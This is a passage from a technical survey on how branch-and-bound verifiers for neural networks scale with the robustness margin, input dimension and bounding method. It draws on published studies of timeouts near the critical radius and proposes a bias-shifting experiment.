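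Some solvers use the equations to eliminate variables and split boxes only in the remaining dimensions. This reduces n, but Wechsung warns that the minima are then very likely to be unconstrained, which brings back the cluster problem. In the companion paper, *Convergence-Order Analysis of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms for Constrained Problems*, Kannan and Barton (2017) find that bounds for the reduced problem can be second order if the problem has a particular separable structure. Without this structure, they show that constraint propagation, which uses the constraints to narrow the range of each variable, can raise the order and make clustering milder.

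### Limits of the estimates

Kannan and Barton describe their counts as conservative worst-case estimates for a small enough ε. The estimates depend on how f and the constraints behave near x\*, so they don't describe a run that spends its time elsewhere. How small ε has to be depends on how far from x\* the linear or quadratic growth holds. In their examples, the estimates are already reasonable at ε around 0.1, and the overestimate shrinks as ε does.

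They also assume that the solver finds the true minimum value early and spends the rest of the run proving it, which they consider realistic for most global solvers. Finally, they assume that each minimizer lies in the interior of a box. The counts therefore leave out minimizers on a corner, where 2ⁿ boxes meet and neither linear growth nor a small prefactor removes them.

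## From finding a minimum to proving a sign: box counts for network verifiers

The box counts so far apply to solvers that look for a minimum. The counts below apply to network verifiers, which only have to prove that the minimum is above zero. These counts are calculated from the cluster results and are not published theorems about verifiers. The cluster literature mentions neural networks in connection with optimization. Zha, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) write in *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* that the standard way of building convex bounds is prone to the cluster problem. They give optimization problems with embedded neural networks as a typical case where these bounds become weak, because every added layer or neuron loosens them.

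### Zero as the best value

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, an early verifier that splits inputs. ReluVal runs the search described in the introduction and tests each box's midpoint for a counterexample before bisecting the box. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Within four hours, ReluVal proved one property that Reluplex, a verifier built on a logic solver, had not settled in five days.

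Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that ReluVal, Reluplex and several other verifiers are forms of branch-and-bound. Their general algorithm minimizes the network's output. To turn it into a verifier, they start the best value at 0 instead of infinity.

This makes a verifier with margin δ equivalent to a solver that has already found the true minimum f\* and has tolerance ε = δ. The solver discards a box once its lower bound is within ε of f\*, and the verifier discards a box once its lower bound is above 0, which is δ below f\*. The two tests are the same when ε = δ, so every earlier count in terms of ε also holds for the verifier, with δ in place of ε. However, a user chooses ε, while δ depends on the network and the region, and nobody knows it in advance.

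### Counting the boxes

Suppose that the bounding gap is close to its limit K·h^β on every small box. A box near a point x, small enough that f barely changes across it, closes once K·h^β is below f(x). Its width can therefore be about (f(x)/K)^(1/β) and its volume about (f(x)/K)^(n/β). Dividing the region's volume by the volume of the boxes, point by point, gives the total:

N ≈ K^(n/β) · ∫ f(x)^(−n/β) dx.

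The integral covers the whole region, so it also counts the wide boxes far from the minimizer. Bisection may halve boxes that are only slightly too wide, so the actual number of boxes can be up to about 2ⁿ times the integral.

To test the estimate on the parabola, let f(x) = (x − 1)² + δ on [0, 2] and bound it with X(X − 2) + 1 + δ. On a box of width h that starts at distance d from the minimizer, the lower bound is d² + dh − h + δ. The box closes once h is below (d² + δ)/(1 − d), so the estimate is twice the integral of (1 − d)/(d² + δ) from 0 to 1. The table compares this with the exact number of boxes that bisection closes, and with the number for the mean value form.

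| Margin δ | Estimate, first-order bound | Boxes closed, first-order bound | Boxes closed, mean value form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 303 | 464 | 16 |
| 0.000001 | 3,126 | 4,270 | 22 |

Making the margin 100 times smaller multiplies the number of boxes by about ten with the first-order bound and adds six boxes with the mean value form.

More generally, suppose f is about δ + c·r^γ at distance r from the minimizer. Within a distance of (δ/c)^(1/γ), f stays between δ and 2δ. By the general growth rule with ε = δ, this region needs a number of boxes proportional to δ^(n/γ − n/β). Outside it, the points between distances r and 2r need a number of boxes proportional to r^(n − nγ/β).

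If γ is larger than β, this number rises toward the minimizer, and the core accounts for a fixed share of the total. If γ = β, it is the same at every r, so the total is proportional to the number of times r can double between the core and the edge of the region, which grows like log(1/δ). If γ is smaller than β, the number falls toward the minimizer and the integral stays bounded.

The function may also be constant along a d-dimensional face, such as a line segment (d = 1) or a flat patch (d = 2), and rise only in the other n − d directions. The volume of the core is then proportional to δ^((n−d)/γ), and covering each unit of volume takes about δ^(−n/β) boxes. For β = γ = 1, the number of boxes grows like δ^(−d).

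| Case | Number of boxes as δ shrinks | Effect of cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| γ > β | δ^(−n(1/β − 1/γ)) | × 100,000 for β = 1, γ = 2 |
| γ > β | the same formula | × 316 for β = 2, γ = 4 |
| γ = β | log(1/δ) | a fixed number of extra boxes for each tenfold cut |
| γ < β | bounded, apart from the boxes at the minimizer | a few extra halvings |
| β = γ = 1, constant along a face | δ^(−d) | × 10,000 for d = 2 |

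The fourth row has an exception because the integral assumes that f barely changes across a box, which is false at the minimizer when γ is smaller than β. For f(x) = δ + |x| and a second-order bound, the box that contains 0 still has to shrink until K·h² is below δ. Each halving leaves only the boxes that touch the minimizer, so the search does about ½·log₂(1/δ) extra rounds with a few boxes each.

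In most verification problems near a decision boundary, the minimizer is on the edge of the region, which can reduce the number of boxes. At the critical radius, f reaches zero for the first time as the region grows, so it must do so where at least one input is at its limit. If f has a nonzero slope in the inputs at their limits, it rises linearly as they move inward, and only the other m inputs can have γ = 2. With a first-order bound, the number of boxes then grows like δ^(−m/2) instead of δ^(−n/2). If four of five inputs are not at their limits, cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the number by 10,000. If the minimizer is at a corner of the region, the number grows only logarithmically.

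ReluVal exploits this by computing an interval for the derivative of the output with respect to each input. If the interval does not contain zero, the output is monotonic in that input, and the program replaces the input's interval with its two endpoints. The search then never has to split that input again, which reduces n for that box.

### The same integral in Lipschitz optimization

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, arrived at this integral from a different problem. They consider an algorithm that knows a constant L such that f changes by at most L times the distance between any two points, and otherwise learns about f only by evaluating it at points of its choice. It must return a point and a certificate that the value there is within ε of the optimum.

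They prove that the number of evaluations is at most proportional to the integral of 1/(f(x) − f\* + ε)ⁿ, restated here for minimization because they maximize. They also prove that no algorithm of this kind can improve on this bound by more than a constant times log(1/ε). For a verifier, ε = δ and f\* = δ, so the expression in parentheses is f(x), and the result is the formula above with β = 1. Hansen and colleagues proved the upper bound in one dimension in 1991 and wrote that extending it to several dimensions appeared difficult.

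The algorithm behind the upper bound is itself a branch-and-bound search. It evaluates f at the center of each cell and subtracts L times the cell's diameter, which gives a first-order lower bound on f over the cell. The lower bound on the number of evaluations holds because too few points leave a gap wide enough for a dip that would change the answer, and a function with that dip has the same values at every point evaluated so far. A constant function therefore takes the most evaluations to certify, about (L/ε)ⁿ, even though one evaluation finds its minimum.

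The theorems establish how the number of boxes grows, but not how large it is. For five-dimensional cubes halved along every side, the constant in the upper bound is about a million, while the constant in the lower bound is below 10⁻¹¹.

The lower bound also does not apply to network verifiers, because they can read the weights. The function 0.3 + ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(x) from the introduction is constant, and linear bound propagation proves it positive after one cut at 0. A method that can only evaluate the function would have to check points all over [−1, 1]. A verifier whose bounds are exact on large parts of the region can therefore need far fewer boxes than estimated from the integral.

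### Bounds on ReLU networks

Plain interval arithmetic is a first-order bound on any network. Wang and colleagues give the example ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]. Both neurons are always on, so the function is x₁ + 2x₂ and its true range is [6, 16]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gets [0, 22]. The gap at each end is 6, the sum of the box's side lengths, 2 and 4. Halving the longer side lowers the gap on each half to 4, and the two halves together give [2, 20].

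Wang and colleagues also prove that the error goes to zero linearly as the boxes shrink. Dividing each side of the input box into N equal parts leaves the computed range too wide by at most 2L·w/N, where w is the width of the input box and L bounds the ratio of a computed interval's width to its input's width. As printed, their formula covers only the N boxes along a diagonal, because it combines the first parts of all sides, then the second parts, and so on. Covering the whole region takes Nⁿ boxes for n inputs, so halving the error bound on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, takes 32 times as many equal boxes.

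ReluVal's symbolic intervals, like linear bound propagation, avoid this error by expressing each neuron's value as a linear function of the inputs. In the example, they return [6, 16] without splitting. The remaining error comes from unstable neurons and depends on the lines a verifier uses to bound them.

ReluVal replaces an unstable neuron's output with a constant range from 0 to u, the top of its input range [ℓ, u]. Where the true output is 0, this allows an error of up to u, which can be nearly the whole width of the input range. The triangle relaxation, which Bunel and colleagues trace to Rüdiger Ehlers's verifier Planet, uses the sloping upper line from the introduction instead. The line's largest error, u|ℓ|/(u − ℓ), is at most a quarter of the width of the input range, which it reaches when the range is symmetric around 0.

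Verifiers that use only one lower line choose its slope between 0 and 1. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes one such verifier. If the lower line has the same slope as the upper line, its error is also at most a quarter of the range. If its slope is 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller error, the error is at most half the range.

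A neuron's input range shrinks in proportion to the width of the input box, and so does the error of each relaxation. All these bounds are therefore first order on a box that contains a kink, a place where some neuron switches on or off. They differ in the prefactor K, and the number of boxes is proportional to Kⁿ, where n is the input dimension. In five dimensions, halving K reduces the number of boxes by a factor of 32.

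### Sharp minima and their cost

The growth exponent also changes for a ReLU network. Near any point, the network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so f changes at a constant rate along any straight line from a minimizer x\* for at least a short distance. If the minimizer is unique, this rate is positive in every direction, because a zero rate would keep f at its minimum along a whole segment. The rates vary continuously with the direction, so the smallest of them is some c > 0, and therefore γ = 1.

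With β = γ = 1, the number of boxes grows only like log(1/δ). The strong form of the cluster effect, in which the number of boxes grows like a power of 1/δ, cannot continue as δ approaches 0 around a unique minimizer of a ReLU network.

A small example shows the slow growth. The function

f(x) = δ + ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−2x) − ReLU(x)

rises with slope 2 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right. On a box [ℓ, u] that contains 0, the triangle relaxation gives the lower bound δ − u|ℓ|/(u − ℓ). Starting from [−1, 2], bisection never cuts exactly at 0. The box that contains 0 always has 0 a third of the way from one end, so its gap is 2h/9. Every other box is free of kinks and closes immediately. For δ = 0.1 the search closes 4 boxes, and for δ = 0.001 it closes 11.

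If no neuron switches at x\*, even this growth disappears. The network is then linear around x\*, so a unique minimizer must be a corner of the region. Once the boxes are too small to reach the nearest kink, linear bounds are exact on the box at the corner, so the verifier can close that box for any positive δ. With interval arithmetic, the verifier has to keep splitting the box at the corner until K·h is below δ, as in the unit-cube example above.

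In several dimensions, logarithmic growth can still be expensive. Suppose that f rises at rate c with the largest coordinate difference from an interior minimizer, and that the gap is K·h on every box. For small δ, each further tenfold cut in δ then adds about

n · 2ⁿ · (K/c)ⁿ · ln 10

boxes. For n = 5 and K = 10c, this is 37 million. If K = 5c, it is about 1.2 million. A verifier can therefore time out on a ReLU network with five inputs even though no power of 1/δ is involved, and in that case a better bound helps more than a larger margin.

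The number of boxes can also grow as a power of 1/δ over a limited range of margins. A face along which f is nearly constant behaves like an exactly flat one as long as the total rise along it is smaller than δ. If f rises by 0.001 from one end of a two-dimensional face to the other, the number of boxes grows like δ^(−2) until δ is around 0.001.

A network that imitates a smooth bowl with many short linear pieces is a similar case. At distances much larger than the pieces, it has γ = 2. If the pieces are 0.01 wide and the bowl is d² at distance d, the minimum looks sharp only once δ is below about 0.0001. For larger margins, the count depends on how the network builds the bowl. If it adds up many weak kinks, a smaller box contains fewer kinks and each causes a smaller error, so the gap falls like h² and the growth stays logarithmic. If strong kinks nearly cancel each other, as in 0.3 + ReLU(2x)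 − 2·ReLU(x), the gap falls only like h, and the number of boxes grows like δ^(−n/2) until the margin is small enough for the search to resolve the pieces. Which of the two happens in a trained network has to be measured, because it is hard to tell from the weights alone.

### Smooth activations

In networks with smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid, an interior minimum usually has γ = 2, so plain interval arithmetic should produce a cluster that grows like δ^(−n/2).

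Linear bounds do better, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short range. If the second derivative of the activation is at most M in absolute value, the line through the activation's values at the two ends of a range of width w is off by at most M·w²/8. For tanh, M is about 0.77, so the error on a range of width 0.1 is at most 0.001. For a ReLU, the maximum error is 0.025 on a range of the same width centered at the kink. Because tanh bends both ways, verifiers sometimes use other lines, but their error also shrinks like w².

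The errors of single neurons then add up through the layers with fixed weights, so the network's gap is at most proportional to h². Linear bound propagation is therefore second order for smooth activations, and with γ = 2 the number of boxes again grows only like log(1/δ).

Zha and colleagues report that McCormick relaxations, a method from optimization that builds convex and concave bounds one operation at a time, are also second order under mild regularity assumptions. They derive conditions under which their own bounds, which are sums of one-variable functions, remain second order as they pass through a network's operations. Their bounds were often tighter than McCormick's on neural networks but took more computation.

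In *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018) applied McCormick relaxations to tanh networks. They used the tightest possible convex and concave bounds for tanh and split only the network's inputs. On a network with two inputs and 47 hidden neurons, this cut the search from 101 variables to 2 and reduced solver time by a factor of more than 190. They minimized the output rather than proving its sign, but the bounds would work equally well in a verifier.

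| Bounds | Network | Order β | Typical γ at a unique interior minimizer | Growth of the number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | ReLU | 1 | 1 | log(1/δ) |
| Linear bounds | ReLU | 1, exact without unstable neurons | 1 | log(1/δ) |
| Interval arithmetic | tanh, sigmoid | 1 | 2 | δ^(−n/2) |
| Linear bounds | tanh, sigmoid | 2 | 2 | log(1/δ) |

Work on verifiers usually states a weaker requirement than a convergence order. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) calls bounds convergent if their width goes to zero as the box shrinks to a point. This guarantees that input splitting ends for any δ > 0, as long as it keeps splitting every side, but it gives no estimate of how long that takes. A margin of exactly zero needs separate treatment.

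### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

The box counts contain n as an exponent, which makes input splitting hopeless for images. An MNIST image, a small picture of a handwritten digit, has 784 pixels, so halving every side of the input box once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Bunel and colleagues and Ferrari and colleagues recommend activation splitting for such problems. In small input dimensions, Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective. A smaller input box tightens the ranges of neurons in every layer, while fixing a neuron may not tighten the ranges in earlier layers.

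Activation splitting on a ReLU network produces a finite search tree. If N neurons are unstable at the start, fixing each of them as on or off gives at most 2^N subproblems. In each subproblem the network is linear and the inputs satisfy linear inequalities, so a linear program finds the exact minimum. The bounding gap is zero, and the subproblem closes for any positive δ.

This works only if the verifier uses the inequalities as well as the signs. In the example f(x) = δ + ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−2x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 2], fixing ReLU(x) as on means x ≥ 0, and f becomes δ + x. Minimizing δ + x over the whole interval [−1, 2] would give δ − 1, but minimizing it with the constraint gives δ. Ferrari and colleagues include such constraints by adding a multiple of each to the linear bound. Here, subtracting 1·x gives δ, a valid lower bound wherever x ≥ 0. Fixing ReLU(x) as off gives the same minimum,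 so two subproblems are enough for every δ > 0, while input splitting needed 11 boxes for δ = 0.001.

The worst-case number 2^N is usually far too high, because most on/off combinations do not occur for any input. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat surface in the input space, and N such surfaces cut an n-dimensional space into at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) pieces. With 50 neurons and five inputs, there are at most 2,369,936 pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ combinations. The number of pieces still grows quickly with more inputs, and the verifier may have to spend time on impossible combinations before it rules them out.

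Part of the cluster argument still applies. The verifier must split every subproblem whose minimum is at or below its bounding gap. Shrinking δ lowers the minimum of every subproblem that contains the minimizer, so more of them must be split. If the order of the splits stays the same, the number of subproblems can only increase as δ shrinks.

The rest of the argument does not carry over to fixing neurons. The step from a gap to a number of boxes relied on the gap falling like K·h^β as boxes shrink, and there is no comparable rule for neurons. One split may remove most of the gap and the next may do nothing, depending on how much the neuron contributes to the output. The tree also stops growing once δ is smaller than any positive gap that the splitting leaves behind. Its size at that point depends on the number of unstable neurons. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, so the work can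 rise steeply toward the critical radius for a reason unrelated to δ. Separating these two causes requires measured runs at several radii.

Activation splitting no longer has a finite tree when the activations are smooth, because cutting a tanh's input range anywhere leaves two curved pieces, whereas cutting a ReLU's at 0 leaves two straight ones. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose the cutting point for each input range in advance, so that the bounding lines on both sides of the cut fit as tightly as possible, and store the results in a lookup table. Halving a neuron's input range divides its error by about four, so this kind of splitting does have an order, which is 2. The subproblem that contains the minimizer must be cut until its neurons' total error is below δ, which takes about ½·log₂(1/δ) halvings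 for each neuron that matters.

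## What verifiers do on inputs close to a decision boundary, 2018 to 2026

Verification queries are easy when the perturbation radius ρ is far from the critical radius. At a small radius, most neurons are stable and the first bound often completes the proof. At a large radius, an attack that follows the gradient of f downhill usually finds a counterexample quickly. The hard queries lie in between, and people who compare verifiers seek them out.

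### Radii chosen to be hard

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to choose which unstable neuron a verifier should split next. To find test queries that took an existing verifier, BaBSR, a long time, they picked one wrong class at random for each image, so that f was the difference between two scores. They then ran a binary search over ρ with BaBSR and kept only the radii at which it proved the property or ran out of time after an hour. This gave 1,666 queries on a small image classifier.

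| Group | Queries | Average time, BaBSR | Subproblems, BaBSR | Subproblems, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (BaBSR takes under 800 s) | 467 | 545 s | 579 | 253 |
| Medium (800 to 2,400 s) | 773 | 1,370 s | 1,405 | 502 |
| Hard (over 2,400 s) | 426 | 3,128 s | 2,494 | 814 |

The subproblem counts are averages over the queries that every method solved. Lu and Kumar attribute the difficulty to unstable neurons, which are few at small radii. They cannot test this explanation with their queries, because the search picked each radius by how long BaBSR took at that radius.

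The learned rule for choosing which neurons to split used the same bounds on the same queries and needed between a third and a half as many subproblems. It cut the share of hard queries that timed out from 41% to 18%. Under activation splitting, the margin and the radius therefore do not determine the amount of work on their own, since the choice of neurons can change it threefold.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses similar methods, described in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025). For the Oval21 benchmark, a binary search finds a radius at which both an attack and a quick bound fail. For SRI ResNet, the radius is 0.7 times the smallest one at which an attack succeeds. Two more benchmarks use a radius of 1/255, one step of a pixel's brightness scale, and exclude every image that an attack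 or a quick bound can settle.

Within 600 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN solved 210 of 500 queries on Oval21 and 198 of 500 on SRI ResNet. On two benchmarks that used every correctly classified image at a fixed radius, it solved 619 of 703 and 868 of 960. A timeout rate from the competition therefore depends on how the organizers chose the queries as well as on how good the verifier is. On SRI ResNet, most queries went unsolved even though their radius was 30% below the radius at which the attack succeeded. The true critical radius may be well below the attack's, so this result does not show how wide the hard range is.

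### Searching for the critical radius

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched for the critical radius. They tested 12 fully connected ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits on the first 100 training and first 100 test images, excluding the images each network misclassified. The candidate radii ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and each query had a time limit of one hour. The search ran queries at several radii in parallel. When the verifier proved robustness at one radius, the search cancelled all queries at smaller radii, and when the verifier found a counterexample, the search cancelled all queries at larger ones.

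Across all search settings, the training images took 107,495 queries, of which 3,432 timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. In the setting that needed the fewest queries, with two radii at a time, one image took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time. Timeouts accounted for about 5% of that time, so queries that finished must also have been slow.

For 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image (2.65%), the search ended with at least one unresolved query between the largest proven radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample. The share was much larger for networks trained to resist attacks. The table shows test images for three architectures.

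| Network | Training | Mean proven radius | Images with an unresolved query | Average width of the open interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, "nn" | standard | 0.031 | 4.9% | 0.002 |
| | FGSM | 0.174 | 31.5% | 0.003 |
| | PGD | 0.268 | 35.1% | 0.003 |
| Fully connected, 4 × 1,024 | standard | 0.073 | 19.4% | 0.003 |
| | FGSM | 0.223 | 36.0% | 0.003 |
| | PGD | 0.290 | 31.2% | 0.003 |
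| Convolutional, small | standard | 0.138 | 76.3% | 0.012 |
| | DiffAI | 0.149 | 73.2% | 0.006 |
| | PGD | 0.159 | 98.0% | 0.037 |

FGSM training uses images that an attack has altered in one large step, while PGD training uses images altered in many small steps. DiffAI instead trains the network on computed bounds that cover every allowed change to an image. On a larger convolutional network trained with PGD, the search left a query unresolved for every test image.

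Bosman and colleagues attribute the unresolved queries to the complexity of verification close to the boundary between safe and unsafe radii. The percentages alone cannot confirm this, because a failed query counts only if it lies between the largest proven radius and the smallest broken one, which puts it near the critical radius by definition. The width of that interval is better evidence. On the fully connected networks it averages one or two grid steps, so the verifier failed only very close to the critical radius. On the small convolutional network trained with PGD, it is nearly a quarter of the mean proven radius.

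### What predicts a timeout

Kaulen and colleagues tried to predict timeouts in order to stop hopeless runs early. They ran the verifiers α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on up to 11 benchmarks with a limit of 600 seconds. Every 10 seconds, a random forest (a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees) estimated whether the run would time out. Its inputs included the number of unstable neurons, the current lower bound, the size of the search tree and the attack margin, which is the lowest value of f that an attack reached. On average, the forest recognized 84% of the timeouts and stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished. This cut the total running time by 64%.

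The attack margin is an upper bound on δ and often the best available estimate of it. The benchmarks in this study mostly fix one network and one radius and vary the image. This comes closer to isolating the margin than searching over radii does, although the number of unstable neurons also varies between images.

The size of the search tree was the best predictor for all three verifiers. The number of unstable neurons mattered little for α,β-CROWN and VeriNet. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, since no run came close to exploring the full tree. The bounds and the attack margin mattered mainly in the first part of a run. They were the most important features on two fully connected networks where α,β-CROWN first tightened the neurons' ranges with an exact solver, and removing the attack margin made the predictions for these networks worse. A related model using only the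 first 10 seconds of each run predicted the order of the running times on the two networks with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

These importance scores measure how much each feature helps a prediction, which can differ from how much it causes timeouts. If a small margin makes the tree grow, the margin adds little to a forest that already has data about the tree as input. The early predictions mostly avoid this problem, and the margin does help them. The low importance of the unstable neurons is weaker evidence, because their number probably varies much less between images at one radius than between radii.

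### Margin, region size and failed attacks

Failed attacks could also make queries harder near the critical radius, in addition to the shrinking margin and the growing number of unstable neurons. Just beyond that radius, a counterexample exists but is hard to find. Increasing the radius ρ changes both the margin and the input region, so a curve of running time against radius cannot separate their effects.

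The networks trained to resist attacks offer a partial test of whether the margin alone explains the failures. For the "nn" network, the search failed on 35% of the images after PGD training, compared with 5% before. If only the margin mattered, the two rates should be about the same, because δ is zero at the critical radius of every network. But networks trained this way have larger critical radii, and the mean proven radius had grown almost ninefold, which suggests that the larger region made verification harder.

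However, the same step in radius can change the margin by different amounts. Suppose δ falls linearly as ρ grows, from its value on the unaltered image to zero at the critical radius. Then one grid step of 0.002 below the critical radius, the margin is 6% of its starting value if the critical radius is 0.031, but only 0.7% if it is 0.268. The search on the PGD network therefore probably had to resolve smaller margins as well as cover larger regions.

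The small convolutional network gives a cleaner comparison. Its mean proven radii are similar after DiffAI training (0.149) and PGD training (0.159), but the open interval is six times as wide after PGD training. Neither the radius nor the margin at a critical radius explains this difference. DiffAI trains a network to have tight computed bounds, so a smaller bounding gap is the likely cause of the narrower interval after DiffAI training.

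Failed attacks are harder to assess, because it is unknown whether the property holds in an unresolved query. If a network were linear, an attack would find the worst input in one step, however close ρ was to the critical radius. Random sampling would do much worse. At a radius 3% above the critical one, a counterexample would need about 97% of the largest change in f possible in the region, so nearly every influential pixel would have to be close to its limit. Attacks can fail when the network is so nonlinear that the gradient leads to a different local minimum. The verifier then has to keep splitting until a bound or a sample locates the small region where f is negative, which can take as long as a proof with an equally small positive margin.

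The order in which a verifier explores subproblems matters only when the property fails, because the search can then stop at the first counterexample. If the property holds, the verifier has to close every subproblem, and with a fixed splitting rule the number of subproblems is the same in any order. Oliva, a 2025 method that changes this order, therefore helps mainly when a counterexample exists.

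### Cutting away the proven part

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) extends α,β-CROWN to shrink the undecided region. It starts from the linear lower bound on f that the verifier has already computed over a box. The property is proven wherever this bound is positive, even if the bound is negative elsewhere in the box. Ordinary input splitting discards this information and bisects the whole box.

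Relaxed clipping replaces the box with the smallest box around the undecided part. For example, if the linear bound on the unit square is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, the undecided part is the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, and the smallest box around it is [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5], a quarter of the square. In general, the new limit for a variable is the value at which the linear bound reaches zero when every other variable is set to minimize the bound. Computing the new box takes about n operations for n inputs.

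Clipping works better after bisection. If the bound on the unit square is x₁ + x₂ − 1, the undecided triangle touches all four sides, so clipping the square changes nothing. After a cut at x₁ = 0.5, the right half contains undecided points only where x₂ ≤ 0.5, so clipping halves it.

Complete clipping uses the triangle itself to tighten the ranges of individual neurons. In the first example, a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ − 0.75 has the range [−0.75, 0.25] on the clipped box and is unstable. On the triangle its input is at most −0.25, so it is always off and adds no error. To find such a range, the method minimizes a linear function over a box with one extra linear constraint, which it adds to the function with a multiplier t ≥ 0. For each t, the signs of the coefficients determine the minimum over the box. This minimum is a concave, piecewise linear function of t, with kinks only where a coefficient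 changes sign. Sorting the kinks, at most n of them, gives the best t. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues found it more than 880 times faster than a standard linear programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

They tested both versions on three competition benchmarks that verifiers solve by input splitting: the ACAS Xu networks, a set of neural controllers (lsnc) and networks used inside computer systems (nn4sys). In the table, "relaxed" means relaxed clipping after bisection, and the times cover the queries that each method proved.

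| Benchmark | Subproblems: no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time: no clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but saved only 27% of the time, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it removed half the subproblems and nearly doubled the time. Relaxed clipping saved time on lsnc, nn4sys and ACAS Xu. The number of proven properties rose by one on ACAS Xu and did not rise on the other two benchmarks.

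Clipping also works with activation splitting. When the verifier fixes a neuron as on, the neuron's input must be at least 0, and so must the linear upper bound on that input. This gives a linear constraint on the network's inputs, which complete clipping can use to tighten the bounds on neurons in every layer, including earlier ones that the split would leave unchanged. Adding clipping to α,β-CROWN's usual activation splitting raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on Tiny ImageNet. These gains are modest compared with the reductions in subproblems on the input-splitting benchmarks.

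### Cuts along a neuron's switching surface

Input splitting normally cuts parallel to the axes, but a neuron may switch on or off along a slanted surface. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use a small network that computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property to verify is that the output is at most 1. The ReLU(y − x) neuron switches along the diagonal y = x.

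In the box of width h at the corner where x and y are both at most 1, y − x ranges from −h to h, so the linear upper bound on the neuron is (y − x + h)/2. Adding x gives (x + y + h)/2, which reaches 1 + h/2 at the corner. This exceeds 1 at every width, so axis-parallel splitting never finishes the proof. One cut along the diagonal makes the neuron linear on both sides, so the output is y on one side and x on the other, and neither exceeds 1.

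A box-based verifier cannot represent the two triangles directly, so Hjort and Rezine's program switches to new coordinates, one of them proportional to y − x, and computes bounds on a box in those coordinates. This box extends beyond the triangle, and on the side where y ≥ x the bound on the output is still 1.5. But the program has now recorded that the neuron is on, and when it uses this to recompute the bounds in the original coordinates, it gets y ≤ 1 and finishes.

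In deeper layers, the program has only a lower and an upper linear bound on a neuron's input, and these usually differ. It then makes up to three subproblems: one where the lower bound is at least 0, so the neuron is on; one where the upper bound is at most 0, so the neuron is off; and one for the band in between, where the neuron stays unstable. Each cut requires solving small linear programs whose variables are the network's inputs. The method is not guaranteed to terminate, because the band may never become small enough.

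On ACAS Xu, Hjort and Rezine report up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal. Their program is built on ReluVal but uses tighter linear bounds from a later verifier, Neurify. If ReluVal ran with its original bounds, part of the reduction comes from the tighter bounds rather than the slanted cuts.

### Shifting the bias

An experiment that changes only the margin would separate it from the size of the region. It keeps the network, the image and the radius fixed and changes only the constant added to the output:

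1. Choose a network with few inputs, such as one of the ACAS Xu networks, and a region. Compute the minimum m of f over the region as exactly as possible.
2. Replace f with f − m + δ, which has a margin of exactly δ. If the property involves several wrong classes, shift every score difference by the same amount.
3. Prove that the new function is positive for a series of values of δ, such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Count the subproblems, once with input splitting and once with activation splitting.

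The shift leaves every neuron's range unchanged and adds the same constant to the bound on every subproblem. If the splitting rule ignores this constant, a single run at the smallest δ is enough to find the tree for any larger δ, as long as the experimenter saves the lower bound of every subproblem. The tree for a larger δ is the same except that each branch ends as soon as the shifted bound is positive. α,β-CROWN may stop improving a bound once it is positive, so this early stopping would have to be turned off during the run.

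Based on the box counts, the number of subproblems under input splitting should grow like log(1/δ) or a power of 1/δ as δ shrinks. Under activation splitting on a ReLU network, the number should level off at small δ.

A second series would raise ρ and shift the bias at each radius to keep the margin δ fixed. Any increase in subproblems would then come from the larger region and its unstable neurons. A third series, with δ slightly below 0, would measure how long the search takes to find a counterexample when the attack fails.

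None of the timing studies above used this design. Lu and Kumar varied the radius, as did Bosman and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues compared different images.

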